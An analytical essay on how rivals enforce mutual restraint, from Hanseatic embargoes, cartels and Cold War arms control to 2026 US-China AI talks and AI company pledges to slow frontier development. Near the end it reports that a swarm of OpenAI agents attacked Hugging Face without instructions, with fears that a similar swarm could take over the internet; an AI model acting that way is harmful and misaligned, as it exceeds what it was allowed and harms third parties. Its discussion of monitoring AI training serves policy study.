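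The German towns began to discipline one another in 1284. They embargoed Norway that year after Norwegians plundered a German ship, and when Bremen refused to take part, the other towns expelled its merchants from every Kontor (trading post abroad). In 1307 the Germans left Bruges again, this time without the other foreigners, and stayed away until 1309. Bruges kept the resulting agreement, and Flemish trade flourished for about fifty years.

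Bruges had refused to compensate the Germans for losses they suffered in Flanders during the war between England and France. The German towns, whose federation became known as the Hansa, had held their first general assembly in 1356 and taken control of the Kontor. In 1358 they embargoed Flanders and threatened to permanently expel any town or merchant that disobeyed. Bruges offered privileges to Cologne, a member, which refused, and to Kampen, an outsider, which accepted. According to Museumsfernsehen's *Proclamation of the Trade Boycott of Flanders*, grain grew scarce in Bruges, and by the summer of 1360 the Flemish had accepted almost all of the towns' demands. The two sides wrote the new privileges in great detail to leave less room for dispute about their meaning.

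The threat of expulsion may not be why the embargo held. Von der Fehr and Harbord (2018) point out in *On the Enforcement of Trade Embargoes by the Merchant Guilds* that Bremen's merchants traded successfully outside the Hansa for 74 years before they asked to return. The Hansa never expelled another town for refusing to join an embargo, although Prussian towns stayed out of the embargo of Flanders in 1388 and undermined two more in 1438 and 1451.

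Von der Fehr and Harbord think that guilds instead kept merchants from breaking embargoes by demanding compensation from the city. Suppose a guild will end its embargo as soon as the city pays for the damage. A city that plans to pay and bring back the whole guild has no need to protect its reputation with the few merchants who trade during the embargo, so it may as well rob them. Merchants who foresee this stay away without any threat from the guild, even though most of them would receive none of the compensation. The payment must cost the city more than it saved through the abuse, but less than it will gain from the return of full trade.

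Bruges did pay such sums, including 11,100 Flemish pounds in 1392 for confiscated goods and 8,000 in 1438 after the murder of Germans at Sluis. But the embargo breakers of 1388 are hard to explain under this theory too. The Prussian towns kept trading in Flanders throughout the embargo under special concessions, although the theory implies that they should have expected to be robbed.

Dessí and Ogilvie, in *Social Capital and Collusion*, doubt that guilds did much to protect trade. Most were local associations with little foreign business. The large trading centers often had half a dozen foreign guilds competing for privileges, so a ruler who mistreated one could expect the others to stay. On this view, the joint departure from Bruges in 1280 was unusual.

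An embargo could also fail because the merchants enforcing it were within the city's reach. When the Kontor told the Germans to leave Bruges in 1377–78, the city found out, arrested them and seized their goods, and the Kontor backed down. Anyone planning a response to a breach of an AI agreement has to check for the same weakness. A company would have it, for example, if it planned to cut off a rival while its own models ran in that rival's data centers.

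### The dispute over the Maghribi traders

The Maghribi traders, Jewish merchants who worked around the Mediterranean in the eleventh century, relied on agents to sell the goods they shipped abroad. They had to guard against dishonest agents, who could keep some of the money and blame a poor market. Historians know about these dealings from the geniza documents, papers that survived in a storeroom of a Cairo synagogue.

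In *Reputation and Coalitions in Medieval Trade* (1989), Greif argued that the Maghribi traders formed a coalition. Members exchanged news by letter, and if an agent cheated one of them, none would employ him again. Suppose an agent could steal goods worth 10, and each merchant's future business was worth 2 to him. Losing one employer would not deter him, but losing six would, because their business was worth 12. The other merchants also had a selfish reason to avoid a known cheat, since an agent who had already lost most of his business had less to lose by stealing again.

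Edwards and Ogilvie (2008), in *Contract Enforcement, Institutions and Social Capital*, deny that any such coalition existed. They find that none of Greif's examples demonstrates one, and that the traders used courts to enforce agreements with agents. Greif objects in *Contract Enforcement and Institutions among the Maghribi Traders* (2008) that Edwards and Ogilvie rely on legal actions unrelated to trade. He concludes from a quantitative analysis of the surviving sources that the law played only a marginal part in solving merchants' problems with distant agents.

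Both sides agree that reputation helped enforce agreements. Edwards and Ogilvie accept that some of the traders formed a network of trusted associates who helped enforce contracts informally. The two sides disagree about whether the whole group punished cheats and how much the courts contributed. The case is therefore fair evidence that people who deal with one another often can police each other, but weak evidence that an entire industry would shun a cheat.

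The traders also acted together against a ruler. Around 1050 the ruler of Sicily doubled their tariff to 10%, and they sent their goods to Tunisia instead. He removed the increase after a year. Every trader could easily see a higher tariff, unlike an agent's theft, so they could respond together without a formal guild to investigate.

### Price wars that start without cheating

Members of a cartel agree to sell less so that prices stay high. Each can gain by secretly offering a discount, and a firm that loses sales may not know whether a rival has undercut it or demand has fallen. Green and Porter (1984), in *Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information*, show how an agreement could survive this uncertainty. The firms cooperate as long as the market price stays above a trigger level. If the price falls below that level, they all compete for a fixed number of rounds and then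 cooperate again.

Weak demand can start a price war among cartel members even when nobody has cheated. The firms may know that everyone was honest, but they still have to fight the war. If they held back whenever sales fell, each could cheat and blame weak demand.

The cost of such false alarms can be worked out with the payoffs used earlier, treated now as averages: 5 for cheating alone, 3 for mutual cooperation and 1 for a price war. Suppose the chance of a low price is *b* if one firm cheats and *a* if nobody does. A war of *T* rounds deters cheating when

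δ × (b − 2a) × (1 − δᵀ) ≥ 1 − δ.

The table assumes a discount factor of 0.8 and a 60% chance of a low price when one firm cheats.

| Chance of a low price when nobody cheats | Shortest war that deters cheating | Share of rounds spent at war |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 3 rounds | 3% |
| 5% | 4 rounds | 17% |
| 10% | 5 rounds | 33% |
| 15% | 9 rounds | 57% |
| 20% | No war is long enough | – |

False alarms start unnecessary price wars and reduce the value of the cooperation that a cheat would lose, so price wars have to last longer to deter cheating. At a 20% false-alarm rate, even a permanent price war would not be enough. Two AI developers that relied on ambiguous signs of secret training could face the same limit, and harsher threats would not help. They would need evidence that better distinguishes an honest developer from a cheat, because a cheat could exploit the leniency that helped players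 in laboratory experiments.

### The railway cartel of the 1880s

The Joint Executive Committee was a cartel of American railways that carried grain and other freight from Chicago to the East Coast. Congress did not outlaw price-fixing until 1890, so the railways could organise openly. The committee gave each railway a share of the traffic and circulated weekly accounts, so a railway could see when it had carried less than its share. It could not always tell whether a rival had offered secret discounts.

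Robert Porter, who co-developed the theory, tested it in 1983 with weekly data from 1880 to 1886. He rejected the hypothesis that changes in demand and cost alone explained the price movements, and concluded that the railways had switched between cooperation and competition. He estimated that in cooperative weeks, other things being equal, prices were about 66% higher and the railways carried about a third less grain.

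These estimates show that the railways switched, but not why. Ellison (1994) re-examined the cartel and found some support for Green and Porter's explanation. Other evidence points to causes that the railways could predict. The railways competed with ships on the Great Lakes, which were closed by ice in winter. *Cartel stability and the Joint Executive Committee, 1880-1886* finds that the cartel tended to lower its official rate as the reopening of the lakes approached, and that unexpected changes in demand and the entry of new firms also led to cuts. A planned cut before the thaw is a response to competition from ships rather than a punishment. Mariuzzo and Walsh (2013), in *Commodity Market Dynamics and the Joint Executive Committee, 1880–1886*, allow for such expected changes by adding data from the grain markets to Porter's model.

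*The JEC Revisited* calls the railway cartel "at best partially successful". It broke down often, while a cartel of express delivery companies in the same period never did. The railways were heavily in debt and the express companies were creditors, and the article argues that debt makes a cartel harder to sustain, possibly because a firm with urgent payments to make values immediate income more than the benefits of future cooperation. AI developers that borrow heavily to build data centers could come under similar pressure.

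### How long cartels last

Levenstein and Suslow's *What Determines Cartel Success?* (2006) reviewed studies of many cartels and found that they lasted about five years on average. The average is misleading because many cartels collapse within a year while others last for decades. If half lasted six months and half nine and a half years, the average would be five years, but a cartel that survived its first year would last another eight and a half. An AI agreement that followed this pattern would be most likely to collapse at the start.

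Cheating ends some cartels, but Levenstein and Suslow found that new competitors and changing market conditions are bigger problems. Cartels last longer if their members have a way to revise the agreement. An AI agreement with a fixed limit on computing power would also need a way to revise its terms.

Their later study of international cartels, *Breaking Up Is Hard to Do* (2011), also suggests that retaliation is a poor way to hold an agreement together. Cartels that punished suspected cheats were more likely to collapse from within. Cartels were less likely to break up if they had a scheme for members that sold more than their share to compensate the others. Cartels that were already failing may have had more cheating to punish, so the retaliation may be partly a symptom of failure. Even so, the result fits the history of Bruges, where compensation allowed both sides to resume trade.

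In the international sample, 79% of cartels exchanged sales figures to detect cheating, and about a third arranged payments between members. *Price-Fixing Hits Home* (Levenstein and Suslow, 2015) studied more than 500 cartels that the US Department of Justice prosecuted between 1961 and 2013, and found that cartels were more likely to collapse when their members' finances suggested impatience.

These durations are an uncertain guide to how long AI agreements would last. Researchers mostly study cartels that authorities caught, and those that escaped detection may have lasted longer. Authorities also cut many cartels short, especially after they stepped up enforcement in 1995 and began to offer leniency to members that confessed. A lawful agreement on AI safety would not face that risk, but unlike a cartel, it might not be able to restart after a breach.

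### What existed before the first agreement

The members of these groups already had ties to one another. The Maghribi traders shared a religion and a region of origin, and already wrote to one another about business. Italian merchants could rely on the governments of their home cities to organise an embargo. According to Dessí and Ogilvie, the guilds that traded abroad had usually begun at home, so their members were already organised when they needed to confront a foreign ruler.

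The German towns had less history of cooperation to build on. Their merchants had shared a Kontor in Bruges since 1252, but the towns did not take control of it until 1356, after two embargoes of Bruges and one of Norway. They took about a century to learn to act together, and they could take that long because they lost money and privileges when an embargo failed but could try again.

The railways most resemble today's AI companies, because they were direct competitors with no common membership outside the cartel. They were also the least successful at keeping their agreement. But even they knew a good deal about each other's conduct, because they had made and broken earlier agreements on rates in the 1870s. None of these three famous cases shows strangers succeeding, though three cases cannot prove that strangers never do.

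AI companies with no record of cooperation could start by setting up a joint office to collect facts about training runs and computing power, and later ask it to judge breaches or organise responses. The office would have to be useful to them in some other way at first, as the guilds were, or the companies would have little reason to keep it going.

Rulers often let foreign merchants organise and elect their own officials. Greif argues that this helped the rulers even though it strengthened the merchants, because merchants had little reason to believe a ruler they could not punish. The leading AI developer may likewise gain by helping its rivals detect and respond to any breach of its promise to slow down, because they will otherwise doubt that promise.

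### Who pays for the restraint

A cartel that enforces its agreement well harms its customers more. Grain shippers paid the higher prices that Porter found in cooperative weeks. Dessí and Ogilvie make a similar charge against the guilds, which paid rulers for the right to keep outsiders from trading. Greif sees more public benefit in the early guilds, but he accepts that the Hansa later used its power to crush competitors.

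An agreement to slow AI development could likewise protect the public from a dangerous race, or protect the leading companies from competition. The companies already face an antitrust suit. A pact would be easier to defend if it covered only the most dangerous systems, not prices or ordinary products, and if outsiders could inspect its terms and new companies could join.

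## How rival states have restrained themselves, from nuclear tests to AI talks

The United States and the Soviet Union traded little during the Cold War, so neither could do much to punish the other by withholding trade, as a merchant guild could punish a city. The main threat each could make to enforce a weapons limit was to start testing or building again. They still agreed to several limits, some of which began with one government announcing what it would do on its own.

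### The nuclear test moratorium of 1958–61

In March 1958 the Soviet Union, which had just finished a series of nuclear tests, announced that it would stop testing but might resume if the United States and Britain kept testing. Both were about to begin their own tests and went ahead. The Soviet Union resumed in September.

Meanwhile, President Eisenhower had offered to suspend American tests for a year if the Soviet Union also stopped. The suspension would start on 31 October, when talks on a test ban were due to open in Geneva. Britain made a similar offer. The Soviet Union then exploded two more bombs in the first days of November, which would have ended the moratorium under a permanent trigger strategy. Eisenhower said that the tests freed the United States from its offer, but that it would hold back anyway for the time being. None of the three countries tested again for almost three years,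 although they had signed nothing.

The promises grew weaker. At the end of 1959 Eisenhower declared the United States free to resume testing and promised only to give notice first. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, said his country would not test unless the Western powers did. France, which had made no promise, tested its first bomb in February 1960.

At the end of August 1961, during a crisis over Berlin, the Soviet government announced it would resume testing, and gave the French tests as one reason. It exploded a bomb on 1 September and more than fifty others by early November, including the largest ever, about 50 megatons. The United States tested underground two weeks after the first Soviet explosion, but it wasn't ready to test in the atmosphere until April 1962, almost eight months after the Soviet Union had begun.

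American instruments detected the Soviet explosions quickly, but the United States had missed the months of secret preparation that gave the Soviet Union its head start. An agreement to limit AI training could have the same weakness. Inspectors might discover a forbidden training run within days, but if the violator had already collected the chips and planned the work, its rival could still need months to respond.

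### Kennedy's offer of 1963

In March 1962 President Kennedy said that the United States would never again offer a moratorium on nuclear tests without inspection. But in a speech at American University on 10 June 1963, he offered one for atmospheric tests, promising that the United States would hold none as long as other states also refrained. He also announced that talks on a treaty would soon begin in Moscow. The United States had finished a large series of atmospheric tests the previous November, so the promise required little sacrifice at first.

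The negotiators needed less than two weeks in July to agree on a treaty banning tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. It took effect in October. Neither the United States nor the Soviet Union has tested a nuclear weapon in the atmosphere since.

The ban held partly because each side could check it from outside the other's territory. An atmospheric explosion releases radioactive debris, which aircraft can collect far from the test site. An underground test is harder to identify, because a small one can look like an earthquake on a seismograph. The United States had wanted seven inspections a year on Soviet territory to investigate such signals, and the Soviet Union had offered no more than three. The treaty avoided the dispute by leaving out underground tests.

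This also gave both sides less reason to cheat, because they could develop most new weapons underground. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma above, lowering the temptation payoff from 5 to 3.2 cuts the minimum discount factor from 0.5 to about 0.09, so even very impatient governments would keep the agreement.

The United States also prepared for a breach. To win the Senate's support, Kennedy promised to keep the weapons laboratories strong and to stay ready to resume atmospheric testing. This addressed the failure of 1961, when the United States took too long to respond.

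There were still ambiguous incidents, as when underground tests leaked debris across a border, which the treaty forbade. The two governments complained to each other but kept the ban. They also kept it while outsiders went on testing. China exploded its first bomb in 1964 and tested in the atmosphere until 1980, and France continued until 1974, but neither was close to overtaking the superpowers. Two leading AI developers might have less reason to be patient with an outsider only months behind them.

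The 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty reduced fallout much more than it slowed the arms race. Both superpowers carried out more tests after 1963 than before, nearly all of them underground. An agreement that limited only the release of AI models might last for similar reasons, but it would also leave companies free to keep developing them internally.

### The cuts of 1991

On 27 September 1991, President George H. W. Bush announced that the United States would destroy its nuclear artillery shells and the warheads of its short-range ground-launched missiles. It would also remove tactical nuclear weapons, those meant for use in battle, from its surface ships and attack submarines, and take its bombers off alert. He invited the Soviet Union to do the same but didn't wait for an answer. Eight days later, Mikhail Gorbachev announced similar cuts and added a one-year halt to nuclear tests.

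The two governments did not negotiate these terms or set up inspections to verify them. By contrast, they had needed nine years to conclude START, the treaty on long-range weapons they had signed that July. The exchange fit Osgood's programme of conciliatory steps. It also met his rule that a state keep its ability to retaliate, since both countries kept thousands of long-range weapons.

But the weapons they gave up had become more of a burden than an advantage. After the failed coup in Moscow in August, American officials worried about who would control thousands of small nuclear weapons if the Soviet Union broke up, and Soviet leaders had reason to worry too. With the Cold War ending, neither army had much use for nuclear artillery in Europe. Each side therefore had good reasons to make many of the cuts whatever the other did, so the speed of the exchange is weak evidence of whether rivals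 would give up something they still expected to need.

The lack of verification mattered more later. After the Soviet Union dissolved in December, Russia took over its promises. American officials have since accused Russia of keeping some of the weapons it had promised to give up. Russia disputes this, and without inspections neither side can settle the matter.

### The secret Soviet biological weapons program

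The Biological Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1975, forbids countries to develop or stockpile biological weapons. It has no inspection system. A country that suspects a breach can complain to the United Nations Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. The Soviet Union helped draft the convention, then expanded its weapons program behind a nominally civilian organisation called Biopreparat.

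In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed more than sixty people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. The United States suspected the truth but couldn't prove it. In 1989, about 14 years after the Biological Weapons Convention took effect, a senior scientist named Vladimir Pasechnik defected to Britain and revealed the scale of the Soviet biological weapons program. President Boris Yeltsin of Russia admitted in 1992 that the program had existed.

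Even quick detection might not have deterred the Soviet Union. President Nixon had ended the American offensive biological weapons program in 1969, without waiting for a treaty, because the United States had nuclear weapons and saw little military value in biological ones. The United States did not want to restart the program as a punishment, so the Soviet Union risked embarrassment and sanctions but not an arms race.

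Without inspections, honest conduct also failed to reassure the other side. Ken Alibek, a former deputy head of Biopreparat who emigrated to the United States, later wrote that he had believed the Americans had a secret program of their own. He changed his mind only after visiting American sites in December 1991. AI developers that halted their work in private could face the same problem, because a rival could not tell a real halt from a false one.

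| Restraint | Time needed to discover a breach | What a cheat could gain | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test moratorium, 1958–61 | Days for a test, but months of preparation stayed hidden | A head start in testing new weapons | Ended after less than three years |
| Ban on atmospheric tests, 1963 | Days | Little, because underground tests remained legal | Has held between the two superpowers |
| Cuts in tactical weapons, 1991 | Possibly never | Little at the time, because the weapons had lost most of their use | Large cuts, with Russia's compliance in dispute |
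| Ban on biological weapons, 1975 | About 14 years | Weapons that the other side had given up | The Soviet Union broke it from the start |

Rivals would be far more tempted to cheat on a halt to frontier AI development than they were to resume atmospheric nuclear testing. A halt would therefore need early detection of cheating, including preparations for it, and a rival ready to respond.

### Why inspection can make a state less safe

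Two rival states could often save money by keeping the same balance of power with fewer weapons, yet they rarely agree to do so. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020), the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman trace this to a tradeoff between transparency and security. A state must reveal enough to prove that it is complying, but the same information can show its rival where it is weak and how to attack it. If proof requires more openness than the state can safely allow, the two sides won't find an agreement they both accept.

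Coe and Vaynman examine Iraq after the 1991 Gulf War. Saddam Hussein's government had to convince the world that it had given up its forbidden weapons, but it feared that inspectors would also learn things that could help the United States attack it. Coe and Vaynman find the same tradeoff in the arms competition between the two world wars and in the Cold War.

The earlier payoffs can illustrate the argument. Suppose inspectors have a chance *t* of discovering a breach in time for the other side to respond. A cheat gets 5 if they miss it and 1 if they find it, while a state that complies gets 3. Cheating doesn't pay when

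5 − 4t ≤ 3,

so *t* must be at least 50%. Now suppose that being open enough to give inspectors this chance costs each state *k* × *t* in security. A state will join only if the agreement is still worth at least as much as a race, which is worth 1:

3 − k × t ≥ 1,

so *t* can be at most 2/*k*.

| Security cost of full openness (*k*) | Highest chance of detection a state will allow | Can an agreement hold? |
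|---|---|---|
| 2 | 100% | Yes |
| 3 | 67% | Yes |
| 4 | 50% | Only just |
| 5 | 40% | No |

These limits resemble the ones in Gan's model of a pause, with security taking the place of the money spent on monitoring. A larger budget cannot remove them, and spending more on the same kind of inspection may even make matters worse, because inspectors would learn more about everything else at the site. The states need methods that reveal whether a rival is complying and very little more, as sampling the air for debris did. Because the response window shrinks during a pause, openness that is enough at first may later be too little.

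#### What inspectors would learn at a data center

Inspectors who only count chips would learn fairly little about the models running on them, and a state's rivals can already find many of its largest data centers. But a full declaration would include smaller and better protected sites, giving rivals a list of targets. Supporters of deterrence by sabotage want AI projects to be exposed in this way. On Coe and Vaynman's argument, that exposure gives governments a reason to refuse inspection.

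China has a particular reason to be cautious about declaring its chips, because an honest inventory could show American officials which supplies to cut off next. An inventory that left out smuggled chips would be useless for detecting a breakout. The United States limits China's access to advanced chips, and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told a congressional hearing in early December 2026 that he believed smugglers were moving computers containing the company's chips. Gulf News' *China warns US against imposing a 'technological iron curtain' through export curbs* also describes new American rules that stop Chinese companies from renting such chips in third countries and have reportedly slowed work on some Chinese models.

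Finding out what the chips are doing is more intrusive, because inspectors might see model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), research methods or military work. The leader has more technical secrets to lose, and losing them to its rival would shrink the lead that gives it time to respond. Exempting military data centers would create the same loophole as it would under a shutdown-key scheme.

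Tamper-resistant chips like those Aarne and Petrie describe could help if they proved only that a training run had stayed below a limit. They would reduce the security risk of each check but, like shutdown keys, would do nothing about hidden chips. Data centers are therefore probably harder to monitor than atmospheric tests. They may be easier to monitor than biological laboratories, since a small laboratory can do dangerous work while frontier training still needs a great many chips.

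### Rivals who already knew each other

These Cold War cases are a poor sample of what happens when rivals with no record of cooperation try to cooperate. Historians have much more reason to study agreements that governments reached than those that nobody dared to propose. Governments also tend to limit weapons they can do without, so the success of those limits may owe more to the choice of weapon than to the method of restraint.

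The United States and the Soviet Union also had a history of dealing with each other. They had been allies in the Second World War, and by 1958 they had faced each other in crises and conferences for more than a decade. Kennedy and Khrushchev had been through the Cuban missile crisis less than eight months before the American University speech. By 1991 each side's inspectors had spent three years visiting the other's missile sites under a 1987 treaty. That history gave each side some idea of what the other feared and how it was likely to react, though it did not make them trust each other.

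The United States and China also have a history of this sort, though not in limiting AI. Their navies and air forces have rules for encounters at sea and in the air, and their officers meet to review how well they have followed them. Global Times' *China, US hold military maritime safety talks in Shanghai* (2026) reports two such meetings that year, in Hawaii in May and Shanghai in November, and separate talks on crisis communication in Washington. Both sides see when a ship or aircraft comes too close, so they have repeated evidence of each other's conduct in these encounters, but they have no comparable evidence about AI development.

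### What the United States and China have said about AI

American and Chinese officials held talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. That November, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. The agreement may well hold, because neither leader would want a machine to start a nuclear war, whatever the other did. For the same reason, keeping it would be little evidence that either government would accept a limit that helped its rival.

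In September 2026 the US and China discussed AI in their trade negotiations. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI, to maintain close communication* (2026) reports that China's commerce ministry called this their first AI dialogue within those negotiations. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Chinese Vice-Premier He Lifeng led it, according to *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, an article from the Taiwanese news site UDN.

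Xi then visited the White House on 24 September. Political Wire's *Trump Says No Moves Toward U.S.-China AI Guardrails* (2026) quotes President Donald Trump as saying that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that China did too. But according to the headline of The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026), Xi urged safeguards at the summit while Trump resisted them.

At the summit, the US and China agreed to set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents. The White House said the next high-level exchange on AI's risks and benefits would take place by November, according to ChinaTechNews' *US, China agree on AI incident channel amid push for 'Super Intelligence'* (2026).

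The two sides describe the dialogue differently. The White House named it the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", after Trump's preferred term for AI. Stan reports in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (2026) that both presidents agreed to the term. *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), a Chinese opinion article by Gilad Abiri in Caixin, calls it simply the China–US AI dialogue. "Superintelligence" usually has a much narrower meaning than "AI". The difference could be harmless, but the two governments will need to agree on which systems they are discussing before they can agree on limits.

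They also need to decide what counts as an incident. Bessent said in November that each side should be able to warn the other promptly about serious ones. As EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) points out, neither side has said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

Bessent set out wider aims for the dialogue in a speech on 10 November. The two sides expected to compare methods of testing advanced models before release and wanted to prevent misunderstandings, according to ChinaTechNews' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Abiri suggests that they also discuss what developers must do before they release a system.

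#### The understanding reached in Shenzhen

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions made with AI, and that no major military operation should begin without human involvement. He presented this as one of the main achievements of the trip, according to the Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*.

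The published Chinese account is less specific. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) quotes a report by the state news agency Xinhua that Xi told Trump the two countries should work together to prevent security risks from AI and keep it under human control. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that the military understanding did not appear in any written statement after the talks. By contrast, Trump, Xi and the Russian president, Vladimir Putin, put their names to a declaration that nuclear war must never be fought, according to Anews' *Trump, Xi agreed humans must stay in charge of AI military decisions* (2026).

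Neither government has explained how the understanding would work or how anyone would monitor it, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*. They have not said what counts as a major operation or how much a human must do. An officer who approves every recommendation from a machine within seconds is still involved in the decision. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that China's military has sought to use AI to act faster than its adversaries. That gives it a reason to keep human involvement brief. A rival would see the attack but not how the decision was made. In this respect the promise is more like the ban on biological weapons than the ban on atmospheric tests.

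UDN reported that the governments had confirmed the 27th, apparently of November, for their next AI dialogue. Neither appears to have announced any results by early December.

#### Why neither government is offering to slow down

Trump's position softened a little after Shenzhen, but not on the speed of AI development. *Bessent* (Frudd, 2026) quotes Trump as saying that both leaders wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes" and had agreed on some joint guardrails. Trump also rejected any rules that would destroy "trillions of dollars of value" and told reporters that "whoever wins SI wins". Bessent said that the United States must stay ahead and that the understanding on military decisions had nothing to do with competition. The voluntary accord that the White House signed with American AI companies in September does not restrain Chinese companies.

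If Trump means what he says about winning, talks about safety will not remove the temptation to race unless he comes to believe that the race could end in disaster for the winner. But his public statements are uncertain evidence of what he believes, because a president privately willing to slow down might still talk about winning in order to bargain from strength.

China's public objections concern the terms of competition more than its speed. Beijing has called the American restrictions on rented chips "economic coercion", according to India TV's *China hits back at US over warning to American firms*, and a foreign ministry spokesman warned in December against a "technological iron curtain". Parrack argues that the United States can safely slow down because it has a large advantage in computing power, which the export controls help to preserve. Beijing could therefore see an American proposal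 to pace AI development as a request to accept second place permanently. Washington might relax some controls in return for Chinese restraint, but this would shrink the advantage that makes slowing down seem safe.

Xi's calls for human control are not strong evidence that China would slow down either, because a country that is behind gives up little by supporting restraint. It would be stronger evidence if China accepted a limit on something it could do now and wanted to do.

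### What kind of first step the talks represent

The talks have not yet tested either side's willingness to hold back, because neither government gives up any capability by attending. A government that meant to race would attend too, so attendance doesn't show that a government intends to hold back. The United States further tightened its chip restrictions on 16 November, three days before the presidents met in Shenzhen, so the dialogue has not eased competition in the area Beijing complains about most.

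Like Schelling's rule of "no gas", "keep a human in control" is short, and both governments already say they favor it. It could become a focal point for military AI if they worked out what it required. However, it does not limit how fast either country develops more capable systems.

The contacts are best understood as preparation for a first step. In Scher and colleagues' six-stage scenario, secure channels come well before binding limits. A working incident channel could also reduce the false alarms that made cooperation so expensive in Green and Porter's theory of cartels. If an AI system developed in one country attacked computers in the other, for example, a quick explanation might keep the victim from mistaking an accident for a deliberate attack. The victim would still need some way to check the explanation, since a deliberate attacker would also claim it was an accident.

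The channel could become a modest test of good faith. A government risks little by reporting an incident that its rival has already noticed, but reporting one that the rival would probably have missed is embarrassing and may reveal a weakness in the government's most advanced systems. If it made several such reports anyway, its rival would have some evidence of honesty that speeches could not provide, though still not much evidence that it would give up a lead.

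## What AI companies have promised one another and done

Neither government has yet given up an AI capability for the sake of an agreement. AI companies have gone a little further. In late 2026, Anthropic postponed a major training run, and both Anthropic and OpenAI let outside assessors examine their work, although no contract with a rival required any of this.

The table sorts the record into statements, conditional promises, acts and checks by others. A conditional promise depends on what rivals do. A statement is any other announcement of views or plans, including an unconditional promise. An act changes what a company does, and a check by others helps outsiders find out whether the company has kept its word.

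| Date | Event | Kind |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | Two researchers propose that developers pause together when a model fails a safety test | Statement |
| May 2024 | Sixteen companies promise in Seoul to set limits on dangerous models | Statement |
| 2024–25 | Anthropic and OpenAI reserve the right to loosen safeguards if a rival lacks them | Conditional promise |
| February 2026 | Anthropic makes pausing depend on its lead over competitors | Conditional promise |
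| July 2026 | Employees of AI companies ask for the means to slow development | Statement |
| 12 September 2026 | Anthropic promises to admit outside evaluators, and OpenAI's chief executive promises the same | Statement |
| 29 September 2026 | Six companies sign a White House accord | Statement |
| 15 October 2026 | Anthropic announces that it has given six evaluators access | Act and check by others |
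| 16 November 2026 | OpenAI signs agreements with four assessors | Act and narrower check by others |
| 22 November 2026 | OpenAI publishes a measure of its training progress | Act |
| 30 November 2026 | Anthropic reveals that it has delayed its next large training run | Act |
| 3 December 2026 | The White House announces deadlines under the accord | Statement |

### Promises before the summer of 2026

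In *Coordinated Pausing* (2023), Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett proposed that every frontier developer test its models for dangerous capabilities. If a model failed, its developer would pause the relevant work and notify the others, who would pause similar work until they had suitable safeguards. The scheme could rely on public pressure, an agreement among developers, a single auditor for all of them, or law. Alaga and Schuett warned that an agreement might violate antitrust law. The leading companies never adopted the scheme. Its advantage over later pledges was that one failed test would have given every company the same signal to stop.

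At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies, including Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and the Chinese developer Zhipu, promised to publish the level of risk they would consider intolerable. They also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risk below that level. But each company chose its own level and judged for itself whether a model had reached it, so a rival could seldom have proved a breach. Several companies missed the February 2025 deadline for publishing their policies, and the others do not appear to have done anything about it.

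Some companies then made their safety policies depend on what rivals did. In October 2024 Anthropic reserved the right to lower its required safeguards if another developer was about to reach a dangerous capability without equivalent protection. In April 2025 OpenAI adopted a similar clause that applied if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI promised to confirm first that the risk had really changed, to announce any adjustment, and to remain more protective than the rival.

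These clauses resemble a trigger strategy, but they are a weak deterrent because a rival that drops a safeguard loses little when others drop theirs too. They do more to keep a careful company from falling behind than to stop its rivals from dropping safeguards first.

Anthropic went further in version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which took effect on 24 February 2026. It had previously pledged to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor reported that under the new version, the company would no longer do so if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

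The change is understandable, because a company that stops alone may hand the lead to a less careful rival. But suppose two companies adopt this policy, both count three months as a significant lead, and one is two months ahead. Neither will pause first, even if both would prefer a joint pause. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, by contrast, slowing down is least risky for a leader with a small lead.

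### A call to slow down, and the replies

In July 2026, employees of frontier AI companies published a statement called *Pacing the Frontier*. Its 1,171 signatories included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to deliberately slow automated AI development. They wrote that every company and country was under intense competitive pressure not to slow down alone.

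John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, said he signed because the statement helped establish common knowledge that coordination might be needed. Each company now knows that senior people at its rivals want the option of slowing down, and that its rivals know the same about it. This may lead each company to think the others are more likely to cooperate. But the signatories gave up little by signing, and they asked for the option of a slowdown, not for a slowdown itself.

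In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September, Amodei (2026) asked for the slowdown, under which companies would keep training models, but more slowly. He wanted it because AI had begun to speed up its own development, and because in July a swarm of OpenAI's agents had, without instructions, attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar but more capable swarm could take over the entire internet. He thought that even an extra year or two spent making AI systems follow their developers' intentions could greatly reduce the danger.

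Amodei proposed three steps:

1. Each frontier company gives a team of embedded evaluators ongoing, employee-like access. They check whether it follows its safety practices, report incidents and examine how it trains its models.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to unchecked progress, with government help where the law stands in the way.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, while taking the difficulty of verification seriously.

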